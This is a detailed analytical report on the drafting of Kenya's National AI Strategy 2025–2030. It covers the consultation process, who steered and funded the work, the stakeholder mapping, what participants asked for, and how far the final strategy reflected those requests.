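# How Kenya drafted its National AI Strategy 2025–2030

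## From the first meeting in April 2024 to the launch in March 2025

The Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 is Kenya's first national plan for AI. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy ("the ministry") began work on it in April 2024, with money and advice from Germany, the European Union and other foreign partners, and launched it in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. Nearly 70 countries had adopted a national AI plan by mid-2025, according to OECD figures that Chepkorir (2026) cites in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*. Kenya was the 16th African country to do so, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, is not a fully independent source, because the drafters used its researchers' method for classifying stakeholders.

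A national AI strategy sets out what a government plans to do about AI, through which projects, and at what cost. It is not a law and creates no offences or licences. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) stated that Kenya had no AI-specific laws or regulations, and it pointed to older statutes, such as the Data Protection Act, as a foundation for later ones.

The plan's stated ambition is to make Kenya Africa's leading hub for AI model innovation. It has three pillars. The first, AI digital infrastructure, covers affordable computing, networks and data centres. The second, data, covers the supply and governance of datasets for AI developers. The third, AI research and innovation, covers building and selling models suited to Kenyan conditions. Four enablers support the pillars: governance; talent development; investment; and ethics, equity and inclusion. The ministry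 set goals, objectives, flagship projects (the actions it commits to) and performance indicators for these seven themes.

### Where the idea came from

Kenyan officials had been writing about AI for some years before work on a strategy began. In 2019 a government taskforce on blockchain and AI produced *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya*, a study of what the two technologies might do for the economy. According to the ministry's later summary, the taskforce saw the difficulty of regulation as leaving room for innovation and competition while protecting consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life.

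The National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032, the government's ten-year programme for digital infrastructure, services and skills, explicitly called for a national AI strategy. The strategy was to cover AI's role in the economy, the role of national and county governments in AI investment, research on how people and AI systems interact, safety, access to datasets, ethics, standards and evaluation tools, and human capital. Much of that list reappeared as themes in the finished strategy in 2025, though safety and standards did not get their own themes.

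Two other efforts to govern AI were under way when the ministry started. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya had prepared a Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, which would have set up a new regulatory body and required robotics and AI businesses to register and obtain a licence. TechMoran's *Kenya Kicks-off Development of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reported complaints from IT experts that the bill had flaws and that its sponsors had not involved the people it would affect. The ministry wrote in the final strategy that the bill had lacked meaningful support from government, regulators, civil society or business. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI on 8 April 2024, the same day the strategy process opened.

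### The kick-off and the consultations of 2024

The ministry and GIZ, Germany's development agency, hosted about 70 people from industry, universities, government and civil society at the Mercure Hotel in Nairobi that Monday. Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy* lists four aims for the meeting: to find gaps and opportunities in Kenyan AI, discuss existing initiatives and partnerships, define priorities for the strategy, and gather views on how to develop it. The organisers also wanted a joint action plan that assigned responsibilities.

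Participants covered most of the substance in breakout groups, where they discussed AI's effect on the economy, the need for policy and regulation, talent, the state of the country's computing resources, research, and how to collect data and draw value from it. *Kenya's Path to AI*, which Gichohi wrote for KICTANet, a Kenyan forum on technology policy, reports that law and data governance were prominent in the discussions. In one exercise, participants mapped the people and organisations with the most influence over AI and the most interest in it, considered their motives, and discussed who should help develop the strategy and why.

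TechMoran quotes two speakers, neither of them from the ministry. Bodo Immink, GIZ's country director, called the project "a significant step forward for Kenya". Timothy Waema, the University of Nairobi professor who oversaw the process, promised that his team would compile the day's results and present them at a similar session within two weeks. TechMoran mistakenly calls the whole project "FAIR Forward – Artificial Intelligence for All", which is the name of a wider GIZ initiative that advised the drafters.

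The order of the next events is much clearer than their dates. The ministry describes three large in-person workshops, presumably starting with the kick-off, where participants worked on a road map, a vision, guiding principles and a list of topics. The participants then elected a smaller working group from among themselves. That group met four times in person and twice online to discuss themes, check the findings and comment on drafts.

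Alongside the meetings, researchers reviewed other countries' strategies and used what they learned to design the questions for focus groups, an online survey, town halls in county innovation hubs, and interviews with officials and development partners. The drafters used the results to compile a table of strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, from which they derived the strategy's proposals. Two validation workshops came last, one for the public sector and one for the AI community. The ministry said participants were "largely in agreement".

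The ministry gives no dates for these steps, and CIPIT's history of the process dates only its start, in April 2024. The strategy reports in its legal chapter that the EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, so the drafters were still working on that chapter in August or later.

The ministry published a full version, the *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (2025), marked "draft" on its title page, and took written comments from 14 to 19 January 2025.

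### Four cabinet secretaries

The ministry's cabinet secretary, Kenya's equivalent of a minister, changed three times while the strategy was being prepared.

Eliud Owalo, President William Ruto's first appointee as the ministry's cabinet secretary, held the post at the time of the kick-off. Techweez (2024), a Kenyan technology news site, reported that Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u replaced him on 8 August 2024. The Office of the President of Kenya lists her among 19 secretaries who took the oath together in Ruto's reconstituted cabinet. A little over four months later, in a December reshuffle, Ruto replaced her with William Kabogo, a former governor of Kiambu county. Techweez noted that Kabogo was the ministry's third cabinet secretary in five months.

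Kabogo could not start until Members of Parliament approved him, so Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, ran the ministry in the meantime. Parliament approved Kabogo on 16 January 2025 and he took his oath the next day, according to Kimani (2025), in *CSs Kagwe, Kabogo and Kinyanjui sworn in at State House*. He took over from Mudavadi on 18 January, as Olale (2025) reported in *Kabogo officially assumes ICT docket, urges responsible use of social media*. The ministry had therefore put the January draft out for comment under Mudavadi, and Kabogo took over the day before comments closed.

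This sequence explains an oddity in the final strategy. Kabogo, a man, signed the foreword. Two pages later Principal Secretary John Tanui, the senior official in the ministry's department for ICT, thanks "our Cabinet Secretary" and adds that "her support has been essential in guiding this process". Ndung'u is the only woman who held the post in those months. Somebody probably drafted the acknowledgments between August and December 2024, and nobody corrected them. Tanui may instead have meant to honour her after she had gone, but then he would probably have named her and not written of her as the current holder. The editing was loose elsewhere too. The third chapter repeats, word for word, several paragraphs on AI and other emerging technologies from the second, at the end of a passage about Kenya's economy.

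If that reading is right, it also helps narrow down the missing dates. Tanui thanks contributors to the town halls, focus groups and interviews in the acknowledgments, which suggests that most of the consultation was over before Ndung'u left.

Ndung'u has a doctorate in information systems from the University of Nairobi and had assisted with the Master Plan that called for the strategy, according to her profile at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. While the strategy was being drafted, she spoke about AI at an event beside the UN General Assembly, which Githinji describes in *Kenya advancing policies for optimal deployment of artificial intelligence*. She argued that global debate dwelt on risk, but that many developing countries were in a different position: "you cannot govern what you do not have, produce, or fully understand". She wanted wider access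 to the technology alongside efforts to reduce its risks. The finished strategy has a similar emphasis, with infrastructure, data and research as its pillars and governance among the supports. There is no record that she was responsible for this emphasis, though, and the workshops had begun to set the themes before she took office.

### The launch

Kabogo presented the strategy at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre on 27 March 2025, less than ten weeks after taking charge. More than 500 people from government, industry and academia attended, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a page from the German development ministry's digital programme, BMZ Digital.Global. The EU's ambassador and Germany's deputy ambassador spoke.

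Kabogo told them, "Kenya will not be a spectator; we will be architects of our digital destiny," according to the ministry's report, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*. He tied the plan to the Master Plan and to Ruto's economic programme. In the ministry's account, he also put AI governance and data together in one of the three pillars, whereas the printed strategy lists governance as an enabler.

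Tanui spoke about carrying out the plan. He mentioned existing innovation hubs and a new centre, set up with the UN Development Programme, to train public servants in digital and AI skills. Before the event, he had said in *ICT Ministry Set To Launch The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* that Kenya would be a "pacesetter" in AI, particularly within Africa, building on its reputation as the "Silicon Savannah". He had given precision farming and AI-assisted diagnosis as examples of what the country was encouraging.

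The most concrete commitment at the launch was Kabogo's promise to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, which would provide a framework for regulation and funding, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. That meant the bill was due by the end of July 2025. In June 2026, the accounting firm EY (2026) analysed the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which would create an independent AI commissioner and place stricter duties on high-risk systems. The bill had not yet become law.

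The government estimated that the strategy would cost at least 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) by 2030, with half going to digital infrastructure. In late November 2026, it still had no dedicated budget for AI, as Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*.

### The policy that followed

The ministry had listed a national AI policy among the strategy's milestones, and in November 2025 it began writing one. It held an inception workshop at the Radisson Blu in Nairobi with KICTANet and UK International Development, as Tech Africa News reported in *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025). Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for ICT security, gave the keynote in place of the principal secretary. The format resembled that of the April 2024 meeting, with a panel followed by breakout groups on ethics,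 data governance, innovation and regulation.

A new foreign partner, Britain, paid for this process, and KICTANet was the lead implementing partner, according to iAfrica, a news site. A technical committee drawn from universities, civil society, government and startups was to write the text, with substantial drafts due by March 2026 and a final version by June. Mary Kerema, a senior ministry official, described the policy as the overarching framework "from which strategies can be developed", but the committee was designing it after Kenya's strategy had already taken effect.

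The committee missed its June target. On 9 March 2026 the ministry opened a "National Dialogue" on AI to collect public views, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* entries. On 30 June Ruto's cabinet set up its own standing committee to coordinate AI policy across government, according to The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026). The draft policy came out three weeks later. The ministry took comments on it from 21 July (Digital Policy Alert) until 4 August, the deadline in its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026). The public had two weeks to comment, compared with six days for the strategy.

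Control over data is a major theme of the draft. It would have providers of AI platforms ensure that Kenyan law governs data generated in Kenya, and it includes a promise of public investment in local data centres and high-performance computing, according to Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*. CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation based in Kampala, asked for stronger human rights protections and closer alignment with regional and international frameworks. It also observed that Kenya was pursuing several AI processes at the same time, according to Kambua (2026), in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*.

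It is unclear what happened to those comments. Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that Kata told a meeting at Daystar University in September that the policy was at the "draft validation stage". Kata said public participation would begin once the principal secretary and the cabinet secretary had approved the draft. Yet the ministry had closed a public consultation five weeks earlier. Kata may have meant a second round, on a revised text. As of early December 2026, there was no report that the government had approved the policy.

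## Who steered, wrote and paid for the strategy

Annex 1 of the final strategy is the fullest record of who made it. In it, the ministry names eight steering committee members, 24 working group members and seven technical experts. Four people sat on both the committee and the working group, so the total is 35 people. The ministry also credits nine organisations with convening town halls. The annex includes no terms of reference for these bodies and no appointment dates.

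### The committee, the working group and the experts

Wesley K. Martim of the ministry chaired the steering committee, which oversaw the drafting and received the public's written comments in January 2025. The committee's secretary, J. Nusu Mwamanzi, represented the State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy, the part of the ministry that Principal Secretary Tanui runs. Five more ministry officials sat on the committee. The eighth member, Mark Gachara Irura, worked for GIZ and represented FAIR Forward. The annex lists Mwamanzi and Irura each as a "focal point", so the ministry and GIZ probably dealt with each other through them.

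The working group was much more mixed. Companies, a trade body and law firms held ten of its 24 seats. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, had two. Microsoft, the broadcaster Royal Media Services, the Kenya Bankers Association and the law firms Bowmans and B. M. Musau had one each, and the other three went to smaller firms such as Fastagger and Bluebeetle AI. Five seats went to research and civil society organisations, including CIPIT, AI Kenya, Research ICT Africa and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. GIZ had four and the ministry three. The last two went to the Ministry of Defence and the Kenya Bureau of Standards.

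GIZ therefore had more people in the working group than the ministry that owned the strategy. Only Irura and the ministry's three representatives (Mwamanzi, Ann N. Njoroge and Kevin Njeru) also sat on the steering committee. Nobody came from the ministries of health, agriculture or education, although the strategy makes all three sectors a priority. The data protection regulator and the county governments were not represented either.

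The ministry presents the working group, elected by participants in the opening workshops, as representing the wider AI community. It has not published the voting rules, the candidates or the results, and the annex does not show whom the participants elected. They seem unlikely to have freely chosen four employees of the agency paying for the process and three officials from the committee supervising it. Those seven probably had their seats because of their jobs, in which case the workshops elected at most 17 members.

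The members advised on the text but do not seem to have written it. At their six meetings they heard presentations and submitted written suggestions. The ministry describes them as helping a "strategy formulation team" to choose priorities and plan the implementation. Kenya's entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a database of national policies, similarly describes the working group and steering committee as guiding the drafting. The ministry does not say who was on the formulation team, but the seven technical experts are the most likely candidates.

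Waema was the project's lead consultant. Three of the other experts worked for the Global Partnership: Davis Adieno as team leader, Annita Mwagiru as project manager and Linet Kwamboka Nyang'au as a technical expert. Melissa Omino, CIPIT's director, covered law. Leonida Mutuku of the Local Development Research Institute covered technical governance, and Brian Omwenga of the Tech Innovators Network covered the technology itself. It is unclear how Waema and Adieno divided the leadership.

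Nine organisations convened the town halls: two innovation hubs (EldoHub and Lake Hub), Dedan Kimathi University, a startup association, the Data Privacy and Governance Society, the company Qhala, United Disabled Persons of Kenya, AI Kenya and the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA). AI Kenya was also in the working group, but no disabled people's organisation was. KEPSA's ICT board also held a forum on the strategy on 16 August 2024, one of the few consultations with a known date.

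KEPSA called that forum the "KEPSA AI Working Group", which is easy to confuse with the elected group. The elected group also has several names. It is the "Strategy Working Group" in the annex and the "National AI Working Group" in Tanui's acknowledgments, while CIPIT calls it the technical working group. Bowmans called it the "National Emerging Technologies and AI Strategy Technical Working Group" in a statement that appeared in Press Portal's *Kenya Launches National Strategy For Responsible Ai Development* (2025) and, at greater length, in Afriwise's *Unveiling of the National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. These are all the same body, because the firm names Richard Odongo as its representative and he is on the annex's list. The strategy also mentions a "Sectoral Working Group" as evidence of political support for AI. The ministry does not explain what that was, and it may have been a different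 body.

### Money and advice from abroad

The EU and Germany's development ministry, BMZ, paid for the strategy through GIZ's Digital Transformation Center in Kenya. GIZ (2022) said the center was meant to support Kenya's transition to a sustainable digital economy and society. FAIR Forward works under the center and gave technical advice throughout the drafting, according to BMZ Digital.Global.

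The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data ran the project. It is a network of more than 650 organisations, including governments, UN agencies, companies and charities, and the UN Foundation handles its money and contracts. Tanui credits it in the acknowledgments with leading the town halls, focus groups and interviews. The Global Partnership says it only "supported" the consultations, and it recommends the strategy as an example for other countries.

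Tanui thanks two more foreign bodies, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), for helping the drafters learn from other countries' experience. The funding note at the back of the strategy names only the EU and BMZ. IDRC and FCDO may have given advice or paid for related work, but the ministry does not specify.

The government has estimated the cost of carrying out the strategy, but there is no public figure for the cost of writing it. Neither the contract between GIZ and the Global Partnership nor its terms of reference appear to be public.

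The nearest available document concerns an earlier job for the same client. In November 2021, GIZ's *Call for Offers* (2021) sought a contractor for a practitioner's guide for Kenyan AI developers. By June 2022, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data was working on the guide for BMZ and GIZ Kenya, and its *Kenya Legal Expert on Data* (2022) advertised for a lawyer to help. The lawyer would work 35 days at a daily rate, review Kenyan law on AI, and collect proposals for changing specific clauses. The Global Partnership would choose the lawyer, and the UN Foundation would award the contract under GIZ's general terms.

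The guide had its own "multi-stakeholder working group", with members from government, universities, companies and civil society. The arrangement behind the strategy thus already existed two years earlier, with the same funder and implementing organisation and much the same format. If the contracts worked in the same way, the outside experts on the strategy formally answered to the Global Partnership, not to the ministry. The strategy cites the finished 2023 guide in its assessment of Kenya's readiness for AI.

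This history also shows that some early press reports were wrong to treat "FAIR Forward" as the name of the Kenyan project. TechMoran, Digital Watch, Mutisi (2024) in *Kenya partners with GIZ to develop National Artificial Intelligence (AI) strategy*, and Techpoint Africa's *Kenya explores AI advancements to drive digital expansion* all made this mistake. The reports are similar enough to suggest a common press release. FAIR Forward was already active in Kenya by 2021 and has also worked elsewhere. In GIZ's *Call for Proposals 83451508*, for example, it sought a contractor to help measure South Africa's readiness for AI.

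### The stakeholder map

The drafters also ranked the strategy's stakeholders during the literature review, before the interviews and focus groups.

They took their theory from *Framing AI through an African Lens*, a paper by CIPIT researchers. It starts from normative stakeholder theory, which is about what organisations owe the people they affect, whether or not those people have power over them. It adds an "evolving theory of property", in which property rights rest on human rights, so owners must consider the interests of non-owners. A farmer whose data helped train an AI system would have a claim on its developer without owning any part of it. The paper sorts such claims into three kinds: fair economic opportunity, political equality and authenticity.

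The drafters then placed eight groups on a standard grid of interest and influence. They defined interest as a group's right to expect the strategy to address its needs and wants, and influence as its ability to "sanction or reward" the strategy depending on how satisfied it was.

| Group | Examples | Interest | Influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Startup association, consultancies | High | High | Must be involved |
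| Researchers | Universities, AI Kenya | High | High | Must be involved |
| Investors | GIZ, EU, IDRC, FCDO, USAID, venture capital | High | High | Must be involved |
| Customers | Citizens, ministries, business associations | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Infrastructure providers | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the ministry | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Communities | National Assembly, Law Society, KICTANet, African Union | Low | High | Keep informed |
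| Regulators | Data Protection Commissioner, Central Bank | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Media | Media Council, Editors Guild | Low | Low | Inform periodically |

These ratings fit badly with the theory. The drafters defined interest as the right to expect that the strategy would meet one's needs, and they rated that right as strong for foreign funders but weak for Kenya's elected National Assembly. They rated it as strong for citizens too, but judged that citizens had little power to enforce it, so they planned to involve them from time to time. A theory based on political equality and the claims of people without ownership should lead to giving the less powerful more of a say.

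The drafters also rated their own employers and funders. Three of the seven experts came from the University of Nairobi, Strathmore University and the Local Development Research Institute, and all three institutions are listed among the researchers who "must be involved". Any list of AI research in Kenya would include them, so this need not be favouritism, but nobody independent seems to have checked the ratings.

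Some entries are careless. The table lists the ministry as an infrastructure provider with little influence over its own strategy, and lists "Government" again as an investor with a lot of influence. The accompanying diagram places customers and infrastructure providers in two corners of the grid but omits regulators and communities. The final strategy also lists a "Conference of the Parties on AI" among the communities. No such body is known. The January draft, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025), has only "COP AI" in that place. The abbreviation almost certainly stood for "Community of Practice", the name of the group that wrote the German-funded practitioner's guide.

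The map did not determine who joined the working group. Royal Media Services and the Bureau of Standards got seats, although the map listed the media as needing only periodic information and regulators as needing only to be kept informed. The EU, IDRC and FCDO had no seats, although the map listed them as organisations that "must be involved". The map and the membership agree most closely on GIZ.

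### How much the donors shaped the text

Donors had the means to influence the strategy. They paid for it, and GIZ had one seat on the steering committee and four in the working group. The organisation working for GIZ supplied nearly half of the technical experts and led the collection of evidence. FAIR Forward also had its own policy aims. It set out to develop what the Global Partnership's 2022 advertisement called "policy frameworks ready for AI", as well as to widen access to training data and build technical skills.

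FAIR Forward's three aims all have counterparts in the strategy, in the data pillar and in the enablers for talent and governance. But the Master Plan's list of topics for a strategy had already included these subjects, and it matches the strategy's contents at least as well as FAIR Forward's aims do. Digital infrastructure, the largest item in the budget, was not among the three aims.

The ministry formally controlled the process. Its officials held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee, including the chair, and could presumably have rejected anything GIZ proposed. Four of the seven experts, including Waema, came from universities and organisations in Kenya. Kenya had already divided the work this way in its 2023–2027 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, in which the ministry and the president's office lead a commitment covering AI and the supporting institutions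 include GIZ's center, FCDO, Microsoft, KICTANet and CIPIT.

Other evidence for Kenyan control is weaker than it looks. A note at the back of the strategy gives the ministry "sole responsibility" for the contents, but EU-funded publications routinely carry such a disclaimer, mainly to protect the funder. BMZ Digital.Global quotes Omino as saying that the participatory approach grounded the strategy in "a holistic Kenyan perspective", and quotes Mutuku on what Kenya should invest in. It introduces both by their jobs at Kenyan institutions without mentioning that they were technical experts on the project.

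The donors probably had more say over the process than over the contents. Their money made the consultation possible, and their contractor ran it in a format it had used before. GIZ and the EU are not known to have added or removed any particular proposal. Committee minutes or GIZ's comments on early drafts might show that they did, but neither is public. The final strategy warns that Kenya's AI sector "heavily relies" on international organisations and private companies for funding, and that this may limit its autonomy. GIZ evidently did not stop the ministry from printing that warning, although development agencies often make the same point about their own work.

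## What the interviews, focus groups, town halls and survey found

The drafters asked Kenyans for their views on AI in interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy summarises the answers in four pages of the final strategy. The drafters based the interview and focus group questions on the literature review, so participants were partly responding to an agenda the drafters had already set. The questions covered strategic themes, development priorities, and the risks and concerns people associated with AI.

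The ministry also lists consultations with "AI thought leaders" as a separate method. It does not name these experts or report what they told the drafters.

### Interviews with officials and development partners

The interviewees were government officials and what the ministry calls "implementation and development partners" (organisations that run projects in Kenya and foreign agencies that fund them). They believed Kenya could lead in AI because of its startups, growing digital literacy and renewable energy, especially geothermal power, which could supply data centres for the whole region. They also pointed to the government's use of technology during floods and the quick move to remote learning in the pandemic.

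The interviewees' worries were mostly practical. Government offices still kept many records on paper, which left little material for training AI models on Kenyan conditions. Officials might lack the skills to maintain the systems they bought. Small technology companies struggled to raise money and faced high energy costs. Many Kenyans who worked in AI were stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation (labelling the examples that models learn from). Interviewees also mentioned privacy, misinformation, bias and the public's mistrust of AI, and they thought Kenya's ambitions lacked money and a single plan.

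Interviewees complained that donors did little to coordinate their support for AI in Kenya, and that big technology companies had disproportionate influence and took opportunities from smaller firms. The first complaint may have come from donors themselves, since some were interviewed, but the ministry does not specify who made it. Coordination matters a good deal because, as Thiga (2026) reports, most funding for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign grants.

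Interviewees wanted the government to set a clear policy direction, build local datasets and create transparent ways of financing startups. Several said Kenya needed platforms for testing AI, including "sandboxes", where developers can try out systems under controlled conditions. They also wanted it to be clear who is responsible when organisations use AI to make decisions.

Participants also asked for a definition of AI safety for the Global South, and for principles for safe, ethical and inclusive use. The ministry does not explain what they thought the definition should contain. Their other answers suggest that it should cover more than preventing technical failures. It might include, for example, dependence on foreign companies, or models that perform badly because they weren't trained on African data.

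### Focus groups with industry, universities and civil society

The focus groups included people from industry, universities and civil society. At least one consisted of academics, who discussed developing curricula and the funding problems of public universities. The ministry does not say who was in each of the other groups.

Participants asked developers to include local languages and indigenous knowledge in AI systems, to use data that represented Africa's diversity, and to build more of the technology in Kenya. They saw the most promise in agriculture, education and health, where AI might raise crop yields or speed up diagnosis.

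Control over data was a major theme. Participants objected to Kenya's reliance on foreign data centres, which they saw as a threat to its digital independence. They wanted Kenya to be able to process data locally and to have stronger frameworks for securing it. They called on the government to invest in data centres, cloud computing and "edge nodes" (smaller computing sites close to users).

The same groups warned against overregulation, which they feared would hold back innovation, particularly in small and medium-sized companies. They wanted market-friendly policies and less regulatory uncertainty. These positions partly conflict with rules that keep data in Kenya, since such rules are themselves regulation and a small company that rents cheap computing power abroad would bear some of the cost. Participants may have had different rules in mind, or different participants may have made the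 two points, but the summary merges all the groups and doesn't show which.

Participants said that Kenya had too few AI specialists and that university courses lagged behind employers' needs. They proposed teaching AI earlier in school, funding more research and exchanging knowledge with institutions abroad.

### Town halls in the counties

The town halls were meant to take the consultation beyond Nairobi's AI professionals. Participants included technology practitioners and other citizens. The ministry does not list the venues or dates, but the final strategy includes a photograph of one meeting, which the innovation hub EldoHub convened in Eldoret, in western Kenya.

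People at these meetings talked more about how AI might affect their own lives. They were interested in its uses in health, education, farming, media, the creative industries and public services, and in what it could do for people with disabilities. They recommended universal design, which means designing systems from the start so that everyone can use them. This emphasis may have come partly from United Disabled Persons of Kenya, one of the convenors.

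Participants feared that AI would take jobs, particularly in labour-intensive industries, and that unequal access would widen existing inequalities. According to the ministry, participants at every town hall repeatedly discussed threats to personal well-being, including misinformation, loss of privacy and damage to critical thinking and creativity. Nobody is reported to have raised the worry about critical thinking and creativity in the interviews or focus groups.

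Town hall participants wanted more people to have smartphones, faster digitisation, campaigns to explain AI's benefits and risks, and training for people already in work. They asked for a unified legal framework that could adapt as the technology changed. They also asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which was the only request for direct financial protection in any of the findings.

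### The private sector's meeting in August 2024

At KEPSA's forum on 16 August 2024, companies discussed opportunities, gaps, governance and AI's likely impact. KEPSA promised to combine the comments into a private-sector position and send it to the ministry. The final strategy does not mention that position. The forum may have been one of the town halls KEPSA convened, but it is unclear whether the drafters counted it as a town hall, a focus group or neither.

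KEPSA's account describes the ministry's county meetings as still to come, so at least some of the town halls probably took place after mid-August. The strategy's acknowledgments suggest that most of the consultation was over by the December reshuffle, which would have left the organisers about four months for these meetings.

According to the account, the ministry hoped to reach communities on both sides of the digital divide, including women, young people, people with disabilities and other marginalised groups. It has not reported how many people from any of these groups attended.

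### The online survey

People in 17 of Kenya's 47 counties answered the survey, but the ministry does not name the counties. Most respondents worked in universities, civil society or business, and a few in government, the media or multilateral agencies. The survey was open to the public, but these occupations suggest that it circulated mainly through professional networks.

Respondents' top priority for the strategy was research and development. Education and workforce training came second, followed by ethical guidelines and regulation, then healthcare and agriculture, then public awareness. Respondents were most concerned about ethics, privacy and security.

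Participants disagreed about when to regulate. One group wanted to let AI develop first and have the public help shape policy along the way. The other wanted clear laws, policies and a national strategy from the start. The ministry does not give the size of either group. Participants agreed more about transparency. A majority wanted to know how AI systems reach decisions and thought the public should be able to scrutinise the algorithms. The ministry also reports "strong demand" for independent bodies to oversee the use of AI, evaluate projects and regularly assess their effects.

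The ministry reports open disagreement only in the survey, but views on regulation seem to have varied in the other three methods too. Interviewees wanted clear policy direction, focus groups warned against doing too much, and town hall participants wanted one legal framework that was easy to change. A government could cite this evidence to support either early or late regulation.

### How many people took part

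The main accounts of the consultation do not give the number of interviews, focus groups, town halls or survey responses. Neither the final strategy nor the January draft includes these figures. The ministry's entry in the OECD's policy database, which Kenya's national contact point added in April 2026, also lists the methods without numbers. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya National AI Strategy* calls the engagement "extensive" but does not quantify it. CIPIT refers readers to the strategy's methodology section, which does not give the numbers either. Some town hall hosts may have published figures for their own meetings.

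This gap is odd because attendance figures exist for the kick-off and the launch. The final strategy has no annex with data from the consultation, although it has one for image credits.

Without participant numbers, words such as "many", "several" and "majority" mean little. Responses from 17 counties imply at least 17 respondents, so the majority that wanted transparency could be nine people or several thousand. Readers also cannot tell how many people took part in more than one way. AI Kenya, for example, had a seat in the working group and convened town halls, and its members could also have answered the survey. A request that came up through several methods may therefore have come from some of the same people.

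Researchers often use interviews and focus groups to discover what the issues are, and a dozen well-chosen interviews can be enough for that. But researchers need to explain whom they chose and why, and the ministry has not published a list of participants or the questions. It also quotes no participants. Some statements in the findings could have come from either participants or background research. For example, the ministry writes in the part on interviews that more than 40,000 people have received AI training, but it gives no source and does not explain what counted as training.

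The choice of methods also affected who could take part. The ministry reports that 22.7 million Kenyans, or 40.8% of the population, used the internet in early 2024. The other 33 million or so could not easily have answered an online form, and the ministry notes that women are less likely than men to be online. Text messages or phone calls could have reached many more people, since basic mobile networks covered 98% of the population.

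Innovation hubs mostly attract people already interested in technology or business, though they are open to others. Team4Tech (2025) reports that in late 2024 a programme called Digital Platforms Kenya selected 15 hubs to train underserved groups, especially women and young people, and to help small businesses use digital tools. These may not be the hubs that held the town halls. Even so, a person who visits a hub to learn digital skills is probably more hopeful about technology than a farm or factory worker who has never been to one.

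That matters most for the findings about jobs, because the people with the most to lose from automation were probably the least likely to attend. No trade union appears in the stakeholder map, the working group or the list of town hall convenors, though union members may have joined individual sessions. If fear of losing work was prominent even among visitors to innovation hubs, it may be stronger in the wider population.

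The evidence is therefore useful for identifying what some Kenyans wanted and feared in 2024, but it cannot show how common those views were or which mattered most to the country as a whole.

### What happened to five of the requests

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2025) says its town halls and focus groups "ensured community priorities shaped the final strategy". As one check on this claim, the table compares five requests with the strategy's flagship projects, using the strategy's project numbers.

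| Request | Who made it | Closest flagship project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing platforms and sandboxes | Interviewees | Regulatory sandboxes (5.3.5) | Adopted, perhaps more narrowly |
| A definition of AI safety for the Global South, with principles | Interviewees | Local safety standards, ways to enforce them, and a national AI risk and safety institute (5.2.1–5.2.3) | Mostly adopted, without the definition |
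| Public awareness campaigns | Interviewees, town halls, survey respondents | A national campaign (7.3.1) | Adopted |
| Independent oversight | Survey respondents | Ethical impact assessments (7.1.1) and a complaints system (7.1.4) | Weakened |
| Welfare for displaced workers | Town halls | None | Left out |

The awareness campaign is the closest match. It will cover AI rights, misinformation and safe development, and promote AI's benefits, much as the town halls proposed. The ministry will measure success by the percentage increase in public awareness, but it has set no baseline or target.

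The sandbox project differs slightly from what interviewees requested. They wanted platforms for testing AI during development, which could mean computing facilities and test data. The ministry committed to *regulatory* sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision and the regulator uses the results to write better rules. These may include technical facilities but don't have to. The performance indicator for this group of projects is the number of laws reviewed and enacted, so the ministry could meet it without opening a sandbox.

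The ministry went further on safety than the interviewees had asked. It plans to develop local ethical and safety standards, apply them through safety audits, conformity assessments (checks that a product meets a standard) and technical regulations, and set up a national AI risk and safety institute. The strategy does not define AI safety, although its opening table of definitions covers terms as specialised as "retrieval-augmented generation". The ministry presumably left the definition to whoever writes the standards. The strategy also does not specify the institute's powers, budget or place in government.

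None of the reported findings includes a request for an institute. The idea may have come from abroad, since the ministry mentions elsewhere in the strategy that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit encouraged countries to establish such bodies. Two years before the interviews began, the Master Plan had also called for the government to cover safety, ethics and standards. The drafters might have included all three safety projects without interviewing anyone, so a match between a request and a project does not prove that the request led to the project.

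Survey respondents wanted bodies outside the government's control to supervise AI and assess its effects regularly, but the ministry did less to meet this demand. It promised a mandatory ethical impact assessment only for AI in the public sector, and it did not commit to using independent assessors. It also promised a way for citizens to complain, possibly through the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman. That would help people after something had gone wrong, but respondents also wanted continuous supervision. The safety institute could do some of this work if the government made it independent. The AI bill of 2026, which provides for an independent commissioner, comes closer to what respondents wanted.

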